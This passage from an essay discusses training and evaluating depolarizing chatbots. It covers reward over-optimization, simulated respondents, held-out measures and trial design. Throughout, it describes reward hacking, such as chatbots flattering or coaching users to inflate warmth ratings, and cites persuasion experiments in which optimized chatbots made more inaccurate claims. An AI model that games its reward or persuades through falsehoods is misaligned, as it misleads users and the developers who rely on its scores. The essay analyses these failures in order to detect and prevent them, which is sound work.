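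The closest experiment to training on a depolarization score is about persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with chatbots that tried to change their minds. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much people's opinions would shift. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

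Using a reward to choose among draft replies increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points for chatbots built on two open models. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the reward did not depend on accuracy. The gain in persuasion was smaller for leading commercial models, at about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many claims that sounded like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 0.9 in an average conversation.

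The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When told to make up information, one model made more false claims but persuaded people no better. If so, developers could penalize false claims without losing much of the persuasive effect. Depolarization may be different, because a comforting lie about what Republicans think of Democrats could itself make a Democrat feel warmer toward Republicans.

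Persuasion also lasted longer than warmth usually does. Between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. A team might measure warmth after a month to avoid rewarding effects that fade. If agreeing with opponents made people like them for longer, the team might then train its chatbot to change people's politics.

### When further training does harm

Choosing the best of 12 replies is light optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested what happens under heavier optimization in 2022. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, so the researchers could watch the true score while they optimized for an imperfect imitation of it. The true score rose and then fell. For models trained by trial and error, it roughly followed this formula:

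true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. If α is 3 and β is 1, the true score peaks at 7.4 when d is also 7.4, then falls back to zero, where it started, when d reaches 20.1. For any positive α and β, the score returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

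*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the range in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. A different training method doesn't necessarily avoid it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fit methods that don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. In the same paper, correcting for answer length, a well-known shortcut, didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

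Blocking a particular shortcut can still be worthwhile. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model on an AI judge's score for political balance. A balanced answer earns 4 points and a heavily slanted one earns 1. A model could earn the full 4 by hedging, so the judge also scores how helpful the answer is. A depolarizing chatbot could learn to avoid real disagreements, so it might need a similar score for how informative it is about them.

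AI models provided the "true" score in these experiments, so the results can't show where the peak would be for human hostility, or whether there would be one. If there is one, a team that sees only warmth ratings could optimize past it without noticing.

### Simulated respondents

Surveying people after every conversation is slow and expensive, so developers may well survey language models instead. In an example from *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), the model receives a person's background and earlier answers, with instructions to act as a survey participant and respond as that person would. A chatbot could talk with thousands of simulated Democrats overnight and learn from their thermometer ratings.

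These ratings may look realistic and still be useless for training. A model can learn that Democrats rate Republicans at about 20 without learning what would change that rating. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (2026), simulated partisans became warmer toward the other party in every kind of conversation tested, but Santoro and Broockman's real participants didn't become significantly warmer after political conversations.

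*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared simulations with two real trials that encouraged vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. Some of the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the treatments' effects varied erratically in size and direction. Training on data from a pilot helped the models predict individual decisions in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. But a simple statistical model that used the same answers did about as well.

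Other results are more encouraging. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size. Cui, Li and Zhou had language models repeat 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but generally exaggerated them.

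Exaggeration is a problem when the models exaggerate some messages' effects more than others, because an optimizer will then choose whatever they exaggerate most. Doubling every effect would do little harm, because the best message would still rank first. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) found an example of uneven exaggeration. They had OpenAI's o3-mini soften headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC by replacing emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". They then showed either the original or the softened version of each headline to 176 American conservatives and to 176 simulated readers with matching profiles.

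The softened headlines had no significant effect on the real readers. Their trust rose by 0.05 points on a 7-point scale, and an increase of more than about 0.17 was unlikely. The simulated readers' trust rose by 0.27 points. The simulated readers also found the headlines less biased and more complete, and were more open to considering the writer's view. A system trained on the simulated readers would have learned to swap words, with little or no benefit to real readers.

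Using several models wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more models, and every one predicted improvements on all four measures. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that polling many models can't replace polling real people, and finds simulations most reliable when they draw on data from the same survey.

Even real people's ratings can be a misleading reward if developers ask the wrong question. When another 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side, they rated the softened ones as less biased, by 3.7 points out of 100. Developers often ask people to compare two responses, and here that method would have rewarded a difference that readers who saw only one version didn't notice.

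In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini rewrite the headlines more thoroughly, and real conservatives did trust them more. The simulations mostly got the direction right this time, but three of the six models also predicted a backlash among liberals that didn't happen. All six predicted that the changes would work better on people with stronger political identities, but the experiment didn't find this in real readers. A chatbot that used these predictions to decide whom to target would therefore concentrate on strong partisans without evidence that they respond more.

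## How should a system built to depolarize be tested?

Suppose a company trains a news chatbot to raise people's thermometer ratings of the other party. In the company's own surveys, users' ratings rise by 6 points. Users may have come to like their opponents more, or the chatbot may have learned one of the shortcuts that raise ratings without making users like their opponents more. The company can't tell which from the rating it trained on, so someone has to collect other evidence.

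### Measures the chatbot never sees

A held-out measure is an outcome that evaluators record but never use to train the system. The company might train on the feeling thermometer and hold out a quiz on the other side's views, a decision about money, and questions on election rules. A trick that works only on the thermometer would then not improve the chatbot's scores on the held-out measures.

Holding out a different kind of measure protects better than holding out more questions of the same kind. If the chatbot gets users to answer generously, they will probably answer a new warmth question generously too, but generosity won't help them state accurately what Republicans think about taxes.

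Rotating the survey questions helps prevent the chatbot from coaching users on particular phrases. An outside body could write 60 questions about the other party and draw 12 at random for each survey. The control group has to get the same mix of questions, because otherwise a difference in wording could look like an effect of the chatbot.

A held-out measure also loses its value if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the company submits 20 versions that have no effect, and each survey result has a typical chance error of 0.02 SD. The best-scoring version will appear to reduce hostility by about 0.037 SD, which is more than the reranked feeds achieved. A platform that adds polarization measures to its optimization targets, as Stray suggested, therefore needs different measures to evaluate the results.

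### A survey with no visible link

Users who rate Republicans at the end of a friendly chat may answer to please the chatbot. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, describe a way to avoid this. Researchers mail registered voters an invitation to an online survey. Canvassers later visit people who answered, but don't mention the survey. The researchers then email those people a follow-up survey.

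To test the chatbot, a university could recruit people for a survey about life in America. Some weeks later, a separate message would offer everyone a free news chatbot. A random half would get the trained version, and the rest would get the same chatbot without the depolarization training. The university would survey both groups after 12 weeks of use, with the political questions scattered among others about work and health. It would then have both versions switched off and repeat the survey 12 weeks later, since any effect may last only while people are using the chatbot.

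Giving the control group a chatbot also saves a lot of money, because the university can survey fewer people. In an example from Broockman and colleagues, canvassers reach only 20% of the people they try to visit. A 5-point effect on those people shrinks to 1 point across the whole group, so the researchers need about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. Many people will ignore the chatbot too, but if the two offers look identical, the university can survey only those who start using either version and still make a fair comparison.

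In their feed experiment, Stray and colleagues sent the control group's posts through the same server as everyone else's and added the same delay, so slower loading couldn't explain the results.

### What to record

The university should report ratings of each party separately, since about half of the fall in polarization in the feed experiment may have come from people cooling toward their own party. Gamba and colleagues used another safeguard in their study of hostility over policy issues. They asked participants to rate people who agreed with a policy and people who disagreed with it, then counted only the colder rating. Measured this way, hostility doesn't fall when someone merely cools toward their own side, or when they switch sides and become just as hostile to the side they left.

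At the last survey, each person should also make a decision that costs something, such as whether to give up part of a $10 payment so that a stranger from the other party gets paid too. A mediator's effect on emotions can differ from its effect on outcomes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion, but the evidence that it also helped people find deals that benefited both sides, where such deals were possible, was only marginally significant. Measuring emotion alone would have made the AI's advantage look more certain than it was.

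The survey should include questions whose answers the chatbot shouldn't change. For example, a Democrat who comes to think better of Republicans has no reason to think better of dentists. If the chatbot's users rate Republicans 4 points warmer than the control group does and dentists 3 points warmer, they are probably in a good mood or giving higher numbers to everything. Ratings of politicians who refuse to accept defeat are another useful comparison, because people can warm to ordinary Republicans without excusing those politicians. The university has to choose these questions before the results are in, because afterward it is easy to think of a reason why ratings of dentists should have risen too.

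### Does the scale still mean the same thing?

A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude tend to give the same answers, regardless of their group or when they answer. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives an example of invariance failing in research that follows children into adulthood. Agreement with "the child cries easily" is a stronger sign of depression in a 19-year-old man than in a 6-year-old girl.

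The chatbot could change what an answer means in a similar way. If it tells users that decent people trust their neighbours, they may all agree that Republicans are trustworthy, and the question will no longer distinguish those who like Republicans from those who don't. It could also lead users to say "agree" at a level of warmth where they used to say "neutral".

Researchers can test whether a chatbot has changed an attitude or only the answer to one question by asking several questions about the same attitude. Suppose people who like Republicans more also tend to rate them as more honest and more patriotic. If the chatbot makes users like Republicans more, all three ratings should rise in roughly the proportions in which they already vary together. If only one rating rises, the chatbot has probably changed something specific to that question.

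*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) applied this reasoning to an experiment with 1,578 voters, some of whom had a full or shortened conversation with a canvasser about immigration. The outcomes were attitudes toward undocumented immigrants and views on immigration policy. People who started one point more favourable later scored 0.66 points higher on attitudes and 1.03 points higher on policy, a ratio of about 1.55. The full conversation raised attitudes by 0.42 points and policy views by 0.69, a ratio of about 1.65. The two ratios are close, as they should be if the conversation changed one underlying attitude.

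Fu and Green also tested whether the questions worked differently for people who had talked with a canvasser. A model that allowed for such differences fitted somewhat better, but chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.171). They considered this a possible concern, but not a decisive one.

These tests can miss a change that affects every answer equally. If the chatbot gets users to add 5 points to every rating, the results look much as they would if their attitudes had improved. For comparisons between racial groups, *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) relies on anchor items, which are questions that work the same way in every group. For the thermometer, the university could describe a man who is polite to Republicans at work but avoids them socially, and ask both groups how warmly he feels toward Republicans. If the chatbot's users say 45 and the control group says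 40, the users are probably attaching higher numbers to the same feeling.

### People who disappear

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the feed experiment, 3,739 answered the last survey. To check whether the reranking had changed who stayed in the study, Stray and colleagues used traits such as education, income and earlier polarization to predict who would answer. People with the same predicted chance of answering were about equally likely to do so in the treated and control groups.

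When effects are very small, even a slight difference in dropout matters. Suppose warmth follows a bell curve and the chatbot drives away only the coldest 1.1% of the people who would have answered. The average warmth of the rest rises by 0.03 SD, though nobody's attitude has changed.

The university should therefore calculate a worst case. If 80% of the control group and 76% of the chatbot's users answer the last survey, it can remove the coldest 5% of the control group's answers, so that both groups have lost the same share of people, and compare them again. That raises the control group's average by about 0.11 SD, which erases any smaller benefit from the chatbot. This test is harsh, since the missing users were probably not all the coldest ones. The university could narrow the range of possible effects by offering a random sample of dropouts $50 to answer the survey. It should also keep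 following people who delete the chatbot on the first day, because they may be those it annoyed most.

### The price of detecting a small effect

The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect in SDs, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the trial. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Without a baseline survey, r is zero. The table gives approximate results.

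| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group, no baseline | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 |

If participants' baseline answers correlate at 0.8 with their final ones, the test needs 64% fewer participants, because the baseline answers account for most of the differences that already existed between people. Many researchers avoid asking the same question twice because they worry that the first answer will affect the results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argue in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that asking twice improves precision without changing the treatment effect.

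Recruiting even 6,300 people per group is expensive. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or about $107 for each person who answered the last survey. At that rate, two groups of 6,300 would cost about $1.3 million, and two groups of 17,400 about $3.7 million. A platform could recruit its own users for much less.

Better design can also make testing cheaper. Broockman and colleagues estimate that online surveys, a baseline, several questions per outcome and a placebo could together cut the cost of a canvassing experiment from over $1 million to about $20,000. But the $20,000 experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 18 times as many people. When individual questions are unreliable, adding questions can be a better use of money than only adding people.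 In an example by Fu and Green, a team with 500 participants and one poor measure does best to spend an extra $5,000 on two more measures and 300 more participants.

These costs push developers toward measures that move easily. Suppose the company can afford 400 people per group and has no baseline survey. If the chatbot's true effect is 0.03 SD, the trial will find a significant improvement only about 6% of the time, and any such estimate will be at least 0.14 SD, more than four times the true effect. Suppose the company instead asks participants how well the chatbot understood them, a measure that flattery can inflate. If the trained version raises that score by 0.5 SD, about 60 people per group are enough to detect the improvement.

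Testing with language models costs even less. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) has a model score AI mediators of online arguments from 1 to 10, and also tests them with simulated users. *SoCRATES* (2026) bases simulated disputes on real conflicts and varies one feature at a time to show where a mediator fails. Both methods can help rule out bad mediators before people use them, but tests on simulated people can't show whether real people will treat each other better.

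### One index or several requirements

Suppose the university finds these effects in the last week of use. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party | +0.40 |
| Accuracy about the other side's views | 0.00 |
| Money given to an opponent | +0.02 |
| Support for democratic rules | −0.10 |
| Opposition to political violence | 0.00 |

The five outcomes average +0.06 SD, so an index combining them would make the chatbot look like a success. Nearly all of that gain comes from warmth, the outcome the chatbot was trained on, while support for democratic rules has fallen.

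Minimum requirements prevent this. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a rule under which companies release a change only if at least one success metric significantly improves and every guardrail metric is non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out a loss bigger than an agreed margin. With a margin of 0.03 SD on democratic rules, this chatbot would fail. For a depolarizing system, a held-out measure should also have to improve, since the company can too easily produce an improvement in warmth.

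Strict requirements will sometimes block a good product by chance. If a harmless chatbot has an 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements, and the results are independent, it will meet all five only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% would increase the chance of meeting all five to 82%, but would require about 75% more participants.

*AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that develop and test recommender systems. The system combines several business goals into one score, so a change can be accepted even if one metric falls, and it refers worrying results to human reviewers. A company can reasonably trade one source of revenue against another, but a depolarization test shouldn't combine its measures this way, because more warmth doesn't make up for more support for violence. Referring unclear results to people is still useful, because they can order a larger trial before deciding.

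An index makes sense for questions that measure the same thing. Averaging four questions about dislike gives a steadier estimate than using one, and researchers can still report them separately if the treatment's effects don't fit a single attitude. They should fix the formula in advance, because a careless team could otherwise try several and report the one with the most flattering result. In their plan for the feed experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues listed four questions for the polarization index but didn't fully specify how to combine them. They later followed standard practice by subtracting people's ratings of the other party from ratings of their own.

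### Knowing when to stop training

The company may plan to train the chatbot until its warmth score stops rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality can start to fall before the score levels off, so the company needs to base the decision to stop on evidence the training process can't influence. Suppose it saves a copy of the chatbot after each of four rounds. Compared with the original chatbot, the copies score 2, 4, 6 and 7 points higher on warmth, while held-out surveys show true gains of 1, 2, 1 and 0. The company should release the second copy because its true gain is the largest.

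Each of those surveys is expensive, and choosing among many copies would turn the held-out measure into a target. The company could instead compare a few copies, then test the chosen one on new people.

The developer could also limit how far the chatbot's replies move from those of the original model, or how many versions it tries. But as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of plausible scores, each sufficiently correlated with the true goal. A chatbot trained this way would gain less from a trick that works on only one score, but it could still gain from one that works on all of them, such as hinting that kind people give high ratings.

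### Cost, privacy and the choice of goal

Some practitioners want regular outside checks. *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for platforms and policymakers, proposes "holdout" experiments, which exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more. Platforms would have to publish the overall results, submit to an independent audit, measure harm to at-risk groups, and disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Disclosing those metrics matters because engineers whose promotions depend on thermometer ratings will optimize the ratings even if the software doesn't.

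Partnership on AI describes a standard, IEEE 7010, that compares changes in users' well-being with changes among non-users. People who choose not to use a product may differ from its users, so a randomly chosen holdout group gives a better comparison.

Requiring a $1.3 million trial for every update would favour the largest companies and delay improvements. Cheap tests could cover routine updates, with a full trial before the first release and another after any change to what the system optimizes.

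Privacy is harder to protect. The trial links people's political feelings to their use of a product, and a campaign or a hostile government could misuse that information. The university could keep the survey answers and the company could keep the conversations, and they could share only a code for the version each person used. This would limit the damage from a leak but also stop the university from finding out which conversations did harm.

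Hiding the link between the survey and the chatbot also complicates consent. The university could tell people at the start that they might take part in experiments over the coming year, then explain the trial when it ends and let them withdraw their answers.

Someone also has to decide what counts as success. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) lists values that evaluations of recommender systems should consider for everyone with a stake in them, including well-being, human rights and the quality of public discourse. People who never use the chatbot have a stake in it too, if its users become less willing to defend other people's right to vote. Minimum requirements force the company to state how large a loss it will accept on each outcome, so non-users can object to those limits before the chatbot is released. The requirements don't settle whose values should prevail.
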